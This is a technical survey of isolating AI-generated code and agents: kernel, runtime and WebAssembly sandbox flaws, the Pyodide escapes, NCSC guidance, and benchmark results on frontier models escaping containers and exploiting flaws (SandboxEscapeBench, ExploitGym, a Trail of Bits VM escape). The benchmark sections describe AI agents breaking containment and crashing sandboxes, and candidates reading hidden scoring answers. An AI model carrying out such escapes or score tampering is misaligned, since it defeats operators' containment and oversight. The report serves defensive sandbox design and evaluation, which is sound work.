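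DevOps Daily's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail* says that the seccomp policy most teams rely on does not stop it. A stricter policy that allowed only what numerical code needs could have stopped it, because such code has little use for the kernel's cryptographic interface. This supports Carlson's case for starting with nothing allowed, though few operators would have known before April 2026 that blocking this interface mattered.

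More flaws of this kind have followed. vuln.today's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* places Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag in the same family. Dirty Frag, another 2026 flaw, had no patch when the page appeared.

This table covers the runtime and kernel flaws and the Docker Desktop flaw. Copy Fail's score comes from *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), and the advice on fixing it comes from UCLA.

| Flaw | Made public | Class of flaw | Severity | Fix |
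|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9074 (Docker Desktop) | August 2025 | Control interface open to containers | 9.3 (critical) | Docker Desktop 4.44.3 |
| CVE-2019-5736 (runc) | February 2019 | Container can overwrite the runtime | 8.6 (high) | runc 1.0-rc7 |
| CVE-2024-21626 (runc) | January 2024 | Leaked file descriptor | 8.6 (high) | runc 1.1.12 |
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881 (runc) | November 2025 | Race conditions and redirected writes | 7.3 each (high) | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
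| CVE-2022-0185 (kernel) | January 2022 | Memory error in mount handling | 8.4 (high) | Linux 5.16.2 |
| CVE-2022-0847, Dirty Pipe (kernel) | March 2022 | Page-cache corruption | 7.8 (high) | Linux 5.16.11, 5.15.25 and 5.10.102 |
| CVE-2026-31431, Copy Fail (kernel) | April 2026 | Page-cache corruption | 7.8 (high) | Updated kernel, or the distribution's workaround for the affected module |

As with RestrictedPython, the scores understate how much the kernel flaws matter for a code search loop, because they are calculated as if an attacker must first find a way to run code on the machine. Misconfigurations are the easiest problems to prevent, because the operator can find and correct them without waiting for anyone else. An operator can do little about an undisclosed kernel flaw except keep the candidate away from the host's kernel.

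### How gVisor and microVMs shrink the shared surface

Google wrote gVisor, its user-space kernel, in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C. In 2019, gVisor's developers reported that it needed at most about 70 host system calls, and a seccomp filter blocks the rest.

The filter is much more useful around gVisor than around Python, because gVisor's developers know exactly which calls it makes, whereas a filter around a candidate has to allow whatever numerical code might need. The candidate can still attack gVisor's kernel, but if it succeeds, it controls a process with very limited access to the host and needs a second flaw to get further.

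In a microVM, the processor runs the candidate and the microVM's own kernel (the guest kernel) directly. It hands control to the host only for certain operations, such as sending data to a virtual disk. The host handles these with KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that supports virtual machines, and a program that imitates the microVM's devices. The candidate's ordinary system calls never reach the host's kernel.

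In a microVM, a candidate that exploits a flaw like Copy Fail can corrupt the page cache of its own guest kernel, but the host keeps a separate one. Red Hat describes the same arrangement in Kata Containers, which gives each Kubernetes pod (a small group of containers) its own kernel inside a lightweight virtual machine. This protects only what lies outside the virtual machine. If the scorer runs in the same microVM as the candidate, a flaw in their shared kernel can give the candidate access to the scorer.

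Firecracker, a microVM program from Amazon Web Services, keeps the device part to a minimum by imitating only a handful of devices. In 2020, its engineers reported that it had about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, a general-purpose program for the same job, had more than 1.4 million. Firecracker is written in Rust, another language that prevents most memory errors.

An older flaw shows why removing devices helps. VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), disclosed in May 2015, was a memory error in QEMU's emulated floppy disk drive. It had a severity score of 7.7 and could let code escape from a virtual machine even if the owner had no use for a floppy drive. QEMU's developers and the Linux distributions issued patches. Firecracker has no emulated floppy drive to attack. It also comes with a companion program, the jailer, which runs Firecracker itself inside namespaces, a control group and a seccomp filter,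 so an attacker who breaks out through a virtual device is still inside a sandbox.

### Flaws in gVisor and virtual machines

Both gVisor and Firecracker have had security flaws. In 2018, gVisor's filter allowed a host call it should have blocked, which let sandboxed code rename files on the host (CVE-2018-16359). Google fixed it that August. Firecracker versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 had a memory error in the channel that connects a microVM to its host (CVE-2019-18960, severity 9.8). Amazon fixed it in December 2019 in versions 0.18.1 and 0.19.1. Rust did not prevent this error because code that shares memory with a guest has to bypass some of the language's checks.

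Fame Systems reports that in a Trail of Bits security test, made public around the start of September 2026, an AI agent escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine built on QEMU and KVM. The researcher, Artem Dinaburg, gave only minor help, such as restarting the computer after the agent had crashed the host's kernel. He concluded that a regular virtual machine is no longer enough to isolate AI agents because its attack surface is "simply too large". He recommended patching quickly and giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and he thought fixes usually take too long to reach older, stable versions.

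The result is stronger evidence against general-purpose virtual machines than against Firecracker, which leaves out most of QEMU's devices. But Firecracker also relies on KVM, so it inherits any flaws in KVM.

Code can also do damage without escaping a microVM if the microVM already has access to something valuable, for example through an open network connection or a stored password. Rutgers University's course notes on containment compare a compromised virtual machine to a compromised physical machine inside the organisation, which can attack the systems around it.

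Researchers compare these designs mostly by their structure and history. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the execution security of coding agents and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. There are good reasons to expect a microVM to be harder to escape than a container, but no one has measured how much harder.

### What the isolation costs

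Firecracker's developers report that a microVM can boot in less than 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MiB of extra memory, and that one host can start up to 150 a second, according to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*. These figures apply only to Firecracker, and they exclude the time Python takes to start inside the machine and the memory that the guest kernel and the candidate use. Docker, whose microVMs for coding agents use different software, warns readers not to apply Firecracker's figures to its product and says only that a microVM can start in seconds.

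The delay hardly matters for many searches. A mathematical candidate that runs for 100 seconds would take about 0.125% longer. Klarna's 6,000 candidates would have needed about 12 minutes of boot time, spread over three weeks. Google's service allows at most 30 candidates in progress at once, which would require about 150 MiB of extra memory.

Booting a microVM for a candidate that finishes in 10 milliseconds would take more than ten times as long as running the candidate, so the operator will be tempted to reuse one microVM for many candidates. A candidate can then leave behind an altered library or a running process, for example, which can affect the scores of later candidates. Restoring the machine to a saved state between candidates avoids this. DeltaBox, a research system that Rashidi describes, saves only what has changed since the last saved state, and can save or restore in less than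 10 milliseconds.

gVisor's costs depend on what the candidate does. Pure calculation runs at nearly full speed, since it makes few system calls. When Young and colleagues measured gVisor in 2019, simple system calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took 216 times as long. Google has since reworked how gVisor intercepts calls and handles files, so the penalty today is probably much smaller. Starting Python with large libraries is still an unfavourable case because it opens so many files.

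Many candidates in machine-learning searches need a GPU, which complicates the choice of sandbox. gVisor can pass a GPU through to the sandbox, but this still exposes some of the host kernel's code, and gVisor supports only selected NVIDIA drivers and commands, according to Adam the Automator. Firecracker supports only a few devices, which traditionally have not included a GPU. An operator who needs a GPU may have to use a larger virtual machine program, which has more code to attack.

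An extra kernel can also remove the need to give an agent access to the host's Docker control socket, which is a dangerous setting. Docker gives each of its microVMs its own kernel and a complete Docker engine, so an agent can build and start containers inside the microVM.

### Official advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The centre wrote the advice, which formal guidance will replace, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions.

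Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants agents to run in a sandbox at all times. It warns that an agent may find and exploit configuration mistakes or flaws in the controls, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of the configuration. Its four-level scale for isolating computation ranges from running an agent alongside other work with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. A container inside a virtual machine falls between the two and provides the layers the NCSC recommends.

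NVIDIA's security testers recommend virtualisation, so that the sandbox has a different kernel from the host. Marchand and colleagues write that the largest cloud providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software still relies on ordinary Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

The NCSC has a second scale, for network access, which Heaton (2026) describes in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. Level 1 allows unrestricted internet access, and level 2 allows access only to an approved list of destinations. At level 3 the agent can reach only the service that runs its AI model. At level 4 it has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

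An agent with a shell needs at least level 3 unless its operator can host the model locally. A candidate in an evolutionary search is easier to cut off from the network, because only the controller has to reach the language model.

The NCSC also advises operators to run the agent separately from the supporting infrastructure and the model, and to have a proxy add passwords to outgoing requests so that the agent never holds them. Operators should be able to halt an agent immediately, which may require cutting off its network and its connection to the model as well as stopping the process. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers the most robust option to be a disconnected environment, with the necessary tools and information downloaded in advance.

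## Does WebAssembly hold better?

A microVM protects the host's kernel by giving the candidate its own kernel, whereas WebAssembly gives the candidate none. The WebAssembly format has no instruction for making a system call, so the candidate can reach the outside only through functions that the host provides.

Restricted Python, by contrast, starts with a full interpreter and removes powers, so any power the designer overlooks stays available. WebAssembly code has only the powers it is given, which is close to the design Carlson wanted for Python in 2013 and makes WebAssembly the strongest of the language-level sandboxes. Most of its failures have come from the software around the format.

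### How the format confines a program

Suppose a loop evolves a function written in C. A compiler turns the function into a module, a file of WebAssembly instructions. According to *Security*, the WebAssembly project's own account of its guarantees, the module must declare in advance every function it can call, along with the types of the inputs and outputs. Before anything runs, the runtime (the program that executes the module) validates the module, checking that the types match and that every jump leads to a valid place in the same function. If any check fails, the runtime rejects the whole module. Most fast runtimes then translate the module into machine code.

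The program keeps most of its data in linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero. If the block holds $M$ bytes, the program can read or write $n$ bytes at address $a$ only when

$$a + n \le M$$

If an address fails the bounds check, the runtime stops the program. An address is often a sum. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a sum that is too large wraps round to a small number, which could pass the check. WebAssembly therefore requires runtimes to compute addresses without wrapping.

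The program also has little control over where execution goes next. A native C program keeps its return addresses, which record where each function should resume, in memory that a bug can overwrite. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, stores them where the program cannot reach, according to its documentation. The program also cannot read or change its own machine code. These rules address memory errors, which by some measures account for 60 to 70% of security bugs, according to Chromium's notes on WebAssembly.

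A WebAssembly program also has no references like those that restricted Python code can follow back to `open`. The host's functions lie outside the program's memory, and the program can call only those that it declares and the host supplies.

WebAssembly programs are also deterministic, with limited exceptions. If a harness gives them no access to clocks or random numbers, rerunning a winning program with a surprising result should therefore produce the same output.

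### Errors inside the program's own memory

The bounds check applies to linear memory as a whole, so it does not separate the objects within it. A candidate that writes past the end of an array can overwrite whatever follows the array in linear memory. Linear memory has no read-only areas, so even data the programmer declared constant can change.

This matters if the operator compiles the candidate and the scoring code into one module. A stray write could then alter the test data or the running score, and the runtime would not stop it. Putting the scoring code in a separate module with its own memory, or outside WebAssembly, removes this risk.

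The same problem arises when Python runs inside WebAssembly. If the harness and the candidate share an interpreter, the candidate can change the harness's variables with ordinary Python code, and WebAssembly does not prevent it.

### Bugs in compilers and runtimes

The guarantees hold only if the runtime implements them correctly, as *Security and Correctness in Wasmtime* (2022) acknowledges. A compiler that omits one bounds check or miscalculates one address can let a program escape the sandbox. Wasmtime's developers write it in Rust, test it continuously with random inputs and have formally verified part of its main compiler, Cranelift. It has still had serious flaws, including a critical one from 2023, listed in RustSec's *Advisories for package 'wasmtime'*, that let programs read and write outside their memory on x86-64, the usual processor type in servers.

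In spring 2026, Wasmtime's team built a system of several large language model agents that looked for bugs in its code and then tried to reproduce each one, according to *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) by the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime. The system found 11 security flaws in three weeks, and a user found a twelfth in ordinary use. Two of the 11 were critical sandbox escapes, which doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history.

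Neither critical flaw affected the most common setup, Cranelift on x86-64. CVE-2026-34971 affected only programs with 64-bit memories running on 64-bit ARM processors. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notes that Wasmtime's default Spectre protections blocked it even there. CVE-2026-34987 required Winch, a newer compiler that operators must select themselves, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Wasmtime* (2026).

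The team found no new security flaws after the second week, but more were reported later. By mid-November, stack.watch, a site that collects CVE entries, had counted 65 flaws in the Bytecode Alliance's products in 2026, up from 6 in 2025. The site doesn't record how the later flaws were found, but AI tools probably account for some of the rise, since the team had said in April that it would keep using them. The average severity in 2026 was 6.1, compared with 8.2 in 2022, and many of the autumn flaws only let a program crash the host.

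A few of the flaws were worse. CVE-2026-115889 was in Cranelift, the default compiler, and affected every type of processor. The main line of releases had been free of it since version 43.0.0, which came out before the April announcement, but the older 36 line had it until 36.0.19. Operators who stay on an older line for stability may therefore be running software with flaws that newer versions no longer have.

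Wasmtime can give a program a limited amount of "fuel", which the program uses up as it executes instructions. CVE-2026-115390 was a flaw that let a program run far longer than its fuel should have allowed. It is especially relevant to search because selection could favour a candidate that triggered it by accident.

The table lists the main runtime flaws of 2026, with scores from Bytecode Alliance. For the later flaws, it gives the effect that stack.watch describes.

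| Flaw | Made public | What failed | Severity or effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34971 | April | Cranelift, memory access on ARM | 9.0 (critical) | 36.0.7, 42.0.2 and 43.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-34987 | April | Winch, memory access | 9.0 (critical) | The April patch releases |
| CVE-2026-115889 | October | Cranelift, number overflow while compiling | May allow escape | 36.0.19 and 43.0.0 |
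| CVE-2026-115893 | October | Cranelift, wrong jump target on ARM | Allows escape | 36.0.19, 48.0.7 and 49.0.4 |
| CVE-2026-115384 | October | Runtime, missing type check on callbacks | Crash or escape | 48.0.4 and 49.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-115390 | October | Fuel accounting | Evades time limits | 48.0.3 and 49.0.1 |

These compiler flaws are harder for a candidate to reach than one might expect from their number. Most of them need a module with an unusual structure. In a typical loop, the model writes C or Python, and a compiler that the operator chose produces the module. If the candidate is Python, the module is the interpreter, which is the same for every candidate. An agent that can build and submit its own modules has much more freedom to create the structures that trigger these flaws.

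### Host functions that give away too much

A program with no host functions can compute an answer, but the host has to read it out of memory. Most programs get some host functions. WASI, a standard set of them, provides access to files, clocks and network connections. The host can limit each of these, for instance by giving the program access to only one directory.

Those limits are enforced by the runtime's code, which can contain bugs. CVE-2026-115392, published in October 2026, was a flaw in how Wasmtime handled symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. On macOS and some older Linux kernels, a program with write access to one permitted directory could read and write any file the host process could. Wasmtime's developers fixed it in versions 24.0.13, 36.0.14, 46.0.3 and 47.0.4. Another flaw, CVE-2026-119130, could let a program use a proxy to bypass a list of approved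 web servers. They fixed it in versions 36.0.18, 48.0.6 and 49.0.3.

WebAssembly Micro Runtime, a smaller runtime, had a similar problem in a host function that waits for events. The function checked that the program's memory had room for one result but could write several, so it could overwrite the host's memory even though the program itself stayed within its bounds (CVE-2026-54914, fixed in 2.4.5).

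A candidate that gets no file, network or event functions from the host cannot trigger any of these flaws. Evolved mathematical functions rarely need that access, but an agent that edits files does, and much of WebAssembly's advantage disappears once the host provides it.

### Python inside WebAssembly: the Pyodide escapes

Pyodide is CPython compiled to WebAssembly. Developers like it because it runs inside a JavaScript program with very little setup. Emscripten, the tool that compiles it, also generates a JavaScript layer that imitates an operating system for the interpreter. That layer includes functions that let compiled code run JavaScript in the host.

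In a browser this is fairly safe, since the browser restricts what JavaScript can do, but Node.js normally lets JavaScript open files and start programs. Grist Labs, whose Grist spreadsheet uses Python for formulas, knew about this difference. In a note in Grist's code, it put "sandbox" in quotation marks and wrote that Pyodide "isn't built with sandboxing in mind".

*Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) examined seven products that used Pyodide. Each relied on Python-level restrictions, mainly lists of forbidden modules, to keep code away from the host. In all seven, the lists missed a route to the functions that Emscripten exposes, and as with pysandbox, one missed route was enough to bypass the restrictions.

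n8n, a tool for automating workflows, had the most severe flaw. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* (2025) explains that anyone with permission to edit workflows could run commands on the host with n8n's own privileges. n8n had already introduced a separate process for running native Python, as an option in version 1.111.0, according to GCVE's *GHSA-62R4-HW23-CC8V* (2025). It dropped Pyodide in favour of that process in 2.0.0.

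n8n's replacement sandbox could also be escaped. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes how it failed to restrict some built-in Python objects. In the default setup, this could let an attacker take over the whole n8n host. If the runner was in its own external environment, the attacker might reach only other tasks there. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1.

MITRE's entry on the Grist flaw, *pyodide sandbox option is insecure* (2026), states that "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox barrier." The flaw affected only servers whose operators had chosen Pyodide, and a malicious document was enough to trigger it. *Cellbreak* (Tokarev, 2026) reports that Grist had long recommended gVisor for production and used it for its own hosted service. Tokarev reported the flaw on 30 December 2025, and Grist released a fix three weeks later. The fix runs Pyodide under Deno,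 a JavaScript runtime that blocks access to files, programs and the network unless the operator grants it. An operator can still switch Deno off, which brings the risk back.

Terrarium, a sandbox for AI-generated Python from the company Cohere, had two flaws. The first, CVE-2026-5752, came from a JavaScript object that Terrarium passed to the Python code. The object kept its links to JavaScript's built-in objects, which code could follow to the host. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) credits the discovery to Jeremy Brown, who used AI-assisted research. The attacker became root inside Terrarium's container, which was the next boundary. Cohere fixed this flaw in version 1.0.1 and archived the project, leaving the second flaw, which Tokarev and Pearl had found, unpatched.

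| Product and flaw | Made public | What failed | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n, CVE-2025-68668 | December 2025 | Python restrictions in front of Node.js | 9.9 (critical) | 2.0.0 |
| Grist, CVE-2026-24002 | January 2026 | Python restrictions in front of Node.js | 9.1 (critical) | 1.7.9 |
| Terrarium, CVE-2026-5752 | April 2026 | JavaScript object given to Python code | 9.3 (critical) | 1.0.1 |
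| Terrarium, CVE-2026-61522 | By August 2026 | Python restrictions in front of Node.js | 9.3 (critical) | None |
| smolagents, CVE-2026-10613 | By August 2026 | Python restrictions in front of Deno | 8.3 (high) | Hugging Face removed the component |

The score for the first Terrarium flaw comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026), and the scores for the second and for smolagents come from Tokarev and Pearl.

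WebAssembly's memory isolation did not fail in any of these cases. The bridge to the JavaScript host failed, because it exposed powerful functions protected only by Python restrictions. Deno is a better host than Node.js, but its permissions have to be tight. smolagents had let Deno start other programs so that agents could use their tools, and escaped code gained the same permission. In langchain-sandbox, another of the seven products, Tokarev and Pearl found a route that Deno's permission for starting programs did not cover. The project's maintainers archived it.

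Code can escape to the host without reading files or running commands. Pydantic's mcp-run-python, a server that runs Python for AI models, left the JavaScript bridge open. According to GitLab's entry for this flaw, CVE-2026-25905, Python code could replace the server's tools with altered versions while everything appeared to work normally. A harness that runs Pyodide and the scorer in one JavaScript process would be vulnerable to the same kind of interference.

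### Leakage through the processor

Even a perfect compiler relies on the processor. When a program reaches a bounds check, the processor often predicts the result and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the work, but traces can remain in its cache. A program may be able to infer data it isn't allowed to read by measuring small differences in timing. Researchers disclosed this class of attack, Spectre, in January 2018. Its first variant, CVE-2017-5753, has a severity score of 5.6 (medium). No single patch removes Spectre, so compilers, runtimes and operating systems each add partial protections.

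Wasmtime includes such protections, but smaller runtimes may not. For example, zwasm's documentation lists Spectre and timing leaks among the threats the runtime does not protect against.

Spectre lets code read data but not change it, so the main danger to a harness is that a candidate learns hidden test answers. A blind search is unlikely to find this attack, because several precise steps must work together before the score improves at all, so selection can't reward partial progress. A capable model that set out to write the attack would be more likely to succeed. Withholding precise clocks makes the attack harder, and keeping the answers in another process, or better still on another machine, leaves less for it to read.

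### What formal proofs cover

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. WebAssembly suits it well because the format is small and precisely defined. The proofs cover different parts of the system, so an operator needs to know what each one covers.

Cranelift's proofs cover the rules that turn its internal instructions into machine instructions. One of the two critical flaws of April 2026 was in those rules. Wasmtime 32.0.0 had introduced it, and nobody had updated the formal model to match the new code. When the developers did update the model, the verifier flagged the same bug that the language models had found. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to run the verification on every change to the rules.

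VeriWasm, a research tool, checks the machine code a compiler produces to confirm that memory accesses, the stack, global variables and jumps all stay within their limits. The operator then has to trust only the checker, which is much smaller than the compiler. vWasm, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that all programs it produces will stay inside their own memory.

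Neither would have caught the flaws in Wasmtime's file functions. WaVe, a verified runtime, covers such functions with proofs that they stay within the program's memory and the operator's limits on files and network connections. These proofs depend on a model of how the operating system behaves, and the symbolic-link flaw of October 2026 arose from a detail of that behavior that differs between systems.

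None of these proofs covers Spectre or the Pyodide escapes. In the Pyodide escapes, the programs called functions that the host had given them, and a verified compiler would have translated those calls faithfully.

### Where WebAssembly suits a search loop

GPU code is the clearest case where WebAssembly does not hold better. WebAssembly has no GPU instructions, so the host would have to provide functions that pass work to the GPU and its driver. Browsers do this, but their interface is large and would not run the NVIDIA-specific code that many machine-learning searches evolve.

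Native libraries have to be compiled to WebAssembly. Pyodide has builds of NumPy, pandas and many other packages, and coding agents can produce some of the missing ones. For example, Willison used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a database library written in C. But Pyodide doesn't support ordinary Python threads or multiple processes, and its 32-bit memory limits a program to 4 GiB. WebAssembly's 64-bit option lifts that limit, but the vulnerability CVE-2026-34971 required that option.

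WebAssembly also slows programs down. In 2019, Jangda and colleagues found that standard benchmark programs ran on average 45% slower than native code in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome. Compilers have improved since then, so the gap is probably smaller now. The slowdown does little harm when programs are scored on the quality of a mathematical object they produce, but it matters much more when they are scored on speed, because the fastest program in WebAssembly may not be the fastest when run natively.

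Starting Pyodide also takes time. LangChain reported a few seconds for each run of its Pyodide sandbox. At three seconds each, startup for 100,000 candidates would take about 83 hours, compared with about three and a half hours at Firecracker's reported boot time. A small compiled module without a Python interpreter can start in well under a millisecond.

WebAssembly is therefore best suited to an evolved function that takes and returns numbers, especially if the search loop writes it in C or Rust. Such a function needs almost nothing from the host, so the operator can leave out nearly every host function that has caused trouble. Agents with a shell need far more from the host, and a microVM is a more natural boundary for them.

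## How capable are AI models of escaping a container?

Many agents with a shell still run in ordinary containers. Escaping from a container has usually required a security expert, so operators could once assume that the code inside would not escape on its own. Two benchmarks from 2026 test that assumption. SandboxEscapeBench measures how often models escape from containers, and ExploitGym measures the broader skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack.

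### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, needed to let models escape without endangering their own computers. They put each container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, so a model that gets out of the container is still confined. A run has four steps:

1. The harness starts a virtual machine and stores a secret string, the flag, in a file there.
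2. It starts a container inside the virtual machine, with a known weakness built in.
3. The model gets a shell in the container, usually as root. The prompt tells it to escape but does not name the weakness.
4. The run counts as a success only if the model submits the exact flag, which it should be unable to read from inside the container.

Of the 18 tasks, four involve orchestration software such as Kubernetes, eight involve the container runtime and its settings, and six involve the host's kernel and its settings. Ten tasks use flaws with CVE numbers from 2016 to 2024, and the other eight use mistakes such as excessive permissions. A security expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5. Two others rated the tasks independently, and no two raters differed by more than two points on any task.

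| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | Kinds of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Privileged container, exposed Docker socket, writable host directory |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Excessive permissions, access to the host's processes |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | The runc flaws of 2019 and 2024, Dirty Pipe and others |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Flaws in Kubernetes |
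| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | Older kernel flaws and a flaw in another container engine |

### The first results

The researchers first tested nine models, with five runs per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per run. (Tokens are the words or parts of words that language models read and write.) The table shows the share of all runs that succeeded for five of the models.

| Model | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
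|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.24 |

Success depended heavily on the level. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of their runs at level 3, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of its runs overall, so it must have escaped in nearly all of its 30 runs at levels 1 and 2. Those levels consist of setup mistakes that operators make in practice, and many runs cost only about a dollar.

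In a later update, Marchand and colleagues give 56% for Opus 4.5 instead of 49%. They describe the new figure as a share of runs but compare it with the share of tasks that a newer model solved at least once. Ten of 18 tasks is 56%, so the figure is probably the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once in five runs.

GPT-5.2 did much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but their transcripts point to another cause. GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, whereas Opus 4.5 never gave up early. GPT-5.2 also used the language of refusal in about 46% of all its runs, often asking for authorisation. Its score of 0.27 therefore probably understates what it could do.

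During development, models also reached the flag by four routes that the researchers had not intended. The researchers closed each one and checked the transcripts of later successes for more. Since even people who study sandboxes missed these openings in small setups they had built themselves, an operator who has only looked over a container's settings should not be very confident in them.

### Why more computation helps

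The researchers also calculated what each model's success rate would have been if they had stopped every run at a given number of tokens. The rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

$$s \approx a + b \log_{10} T$$

where $s$ is the share of runs that succeed, $T$ is the number of tokens allowed per run, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the tasks. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds about $b$ to the success rate, so going from 100,000 tokens to a million helps about as much as going from one million to ten million. The rule can hold only over a limited range, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

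One simple explanation is that each escape takes a minimum amount of work, and that this minimum varies widely between tasks. Each tenfold increase in work would then bring a similar number of new tasks within reach. On a single task, though, the success rate may stay at zero until the model reaches the minimum, then jump. In one task, nearly all the successful runs used a similar number of tokens, which suggests such a threshold. In another, successful runs varied greatly in length, so many short attempts might work as well as one long one.

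A failure on a small token budget is therefore weak evidence that a container will hold. Marchand and colleagues warn against ruling out an escape because none occurred within, say, 100,000 tokens. Five runs are also few, since a model that solves a task 30% of the time would fail all five about 17% of the time.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness was present. Both then did much better on budgets below 100,000 tokens, which suggests that they had spent most of their early effort finding the flaw. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The models in this benchmark had no search tool, and an agent that can search the web for flaws in the software containing it may get a similar advantage.

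### Claude Mythos Preview and the crashed sandboxes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Marchand and colleagues tested it and several other new models with up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5.

It did not succeed in every run. The table shows the number of failures for four of the new models, each of which had 90 runs.

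| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs in which the sandbox had crashed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

Models caused these crashes while attempting an escape, and could not run commands afterwards. All of Mythos Preview's failures were crashes of this kind, typically about a sixth of the way through the run, so most of the large budget went unused. Success rates on the harder tasks levelled off as budgets grew, but the crashes may explain much of that, so the plateau does not show that the models had reached the limit of their ability.

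Most crashes affected only the container or the software that manages it, but 18 of the 75 that the researchers counted took down the whole virtual machine. They treat a crash as a failure partly because it would attract attention in a real deployment. It may not attract attention in a code search loop, where many candidates crash because of ordinary bugs. A harness that restarts the machine and moves on would give a failed escape attempt the same low score as a candidate with an ordinary bug.

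The larger token budget explains only part of the improvement over Opus 4.5, which had nearly always kept working until its tokens ran out. The other new models had the same budget and failed about twice as often as Mythos Preview.

The public tasks can no longer show much difference between the strongest models. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as a modest improvement on cybersecurity benchmarks. AISI has a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

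### How far the results carry over

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether a model can escape from a container that has a known weakness, not how often containers have one. The researchers planted every weakness and confirmed that a reference solution worked. Some tasks run Linux kernels from 2016, which few current hosts would use. A model that could use only these flaws could not have escaped from a fully patched and carefully configured container.

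Other conditions also favoured the attacker. Nobody was watching for suspicious activity, so the models had no need to hide. Most started with root privileges inside the container, and they could reach both the host and the internet over the network. But they had only a simple agent program, without lasting memory or specialised tools, and Marchand and colleagues expect that a better one could raise the scores.

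The results apply most directly to agents with a shell, which can read an error message and try again. Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, but more than a tenth of those by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took over 100. A model that writes one function for an evolutionary search gets much less information back, perhaps only a score. It would have to fit the whole attack into code it cannot test first, or spread the work over many candidates. Escaping this way is probably much harder, though a harness that returns a candidate's full output and error messages makes it easier.

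The benchmark did not cover virtual machines, so its results don't show how often a model could have broken out of the outer layer, although an agent did escape from a virtual machine in the Trail of Bits test.

### ExploitGym and the wider skill

A container's strength depends on the host's kernel, so a model's ability to exploit flaws in complex software also matters. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and in the Linux kernel. Each task supplies the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has to turn these into an attack that runs code with privileges it should not have, and prove that the attack worked by retrieving a flag. A second AI model then reads the record of the run to check that the attack used the intended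 flaw.

The researchers first switched off standard defences, such as loading a program at unpredictable memory addresses, and gave each model two hours per task. They then switched the defences back on and repeated the tasks that a model had solved.

| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
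| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped most attacks. The kernel tasks are the closest to a container escape, because the model starts in a restricted process and has to take control of the kernel to get the flag. GPT-5.5, the best model on these tasks, solved 11% of them with the defences off and 4% with them on.

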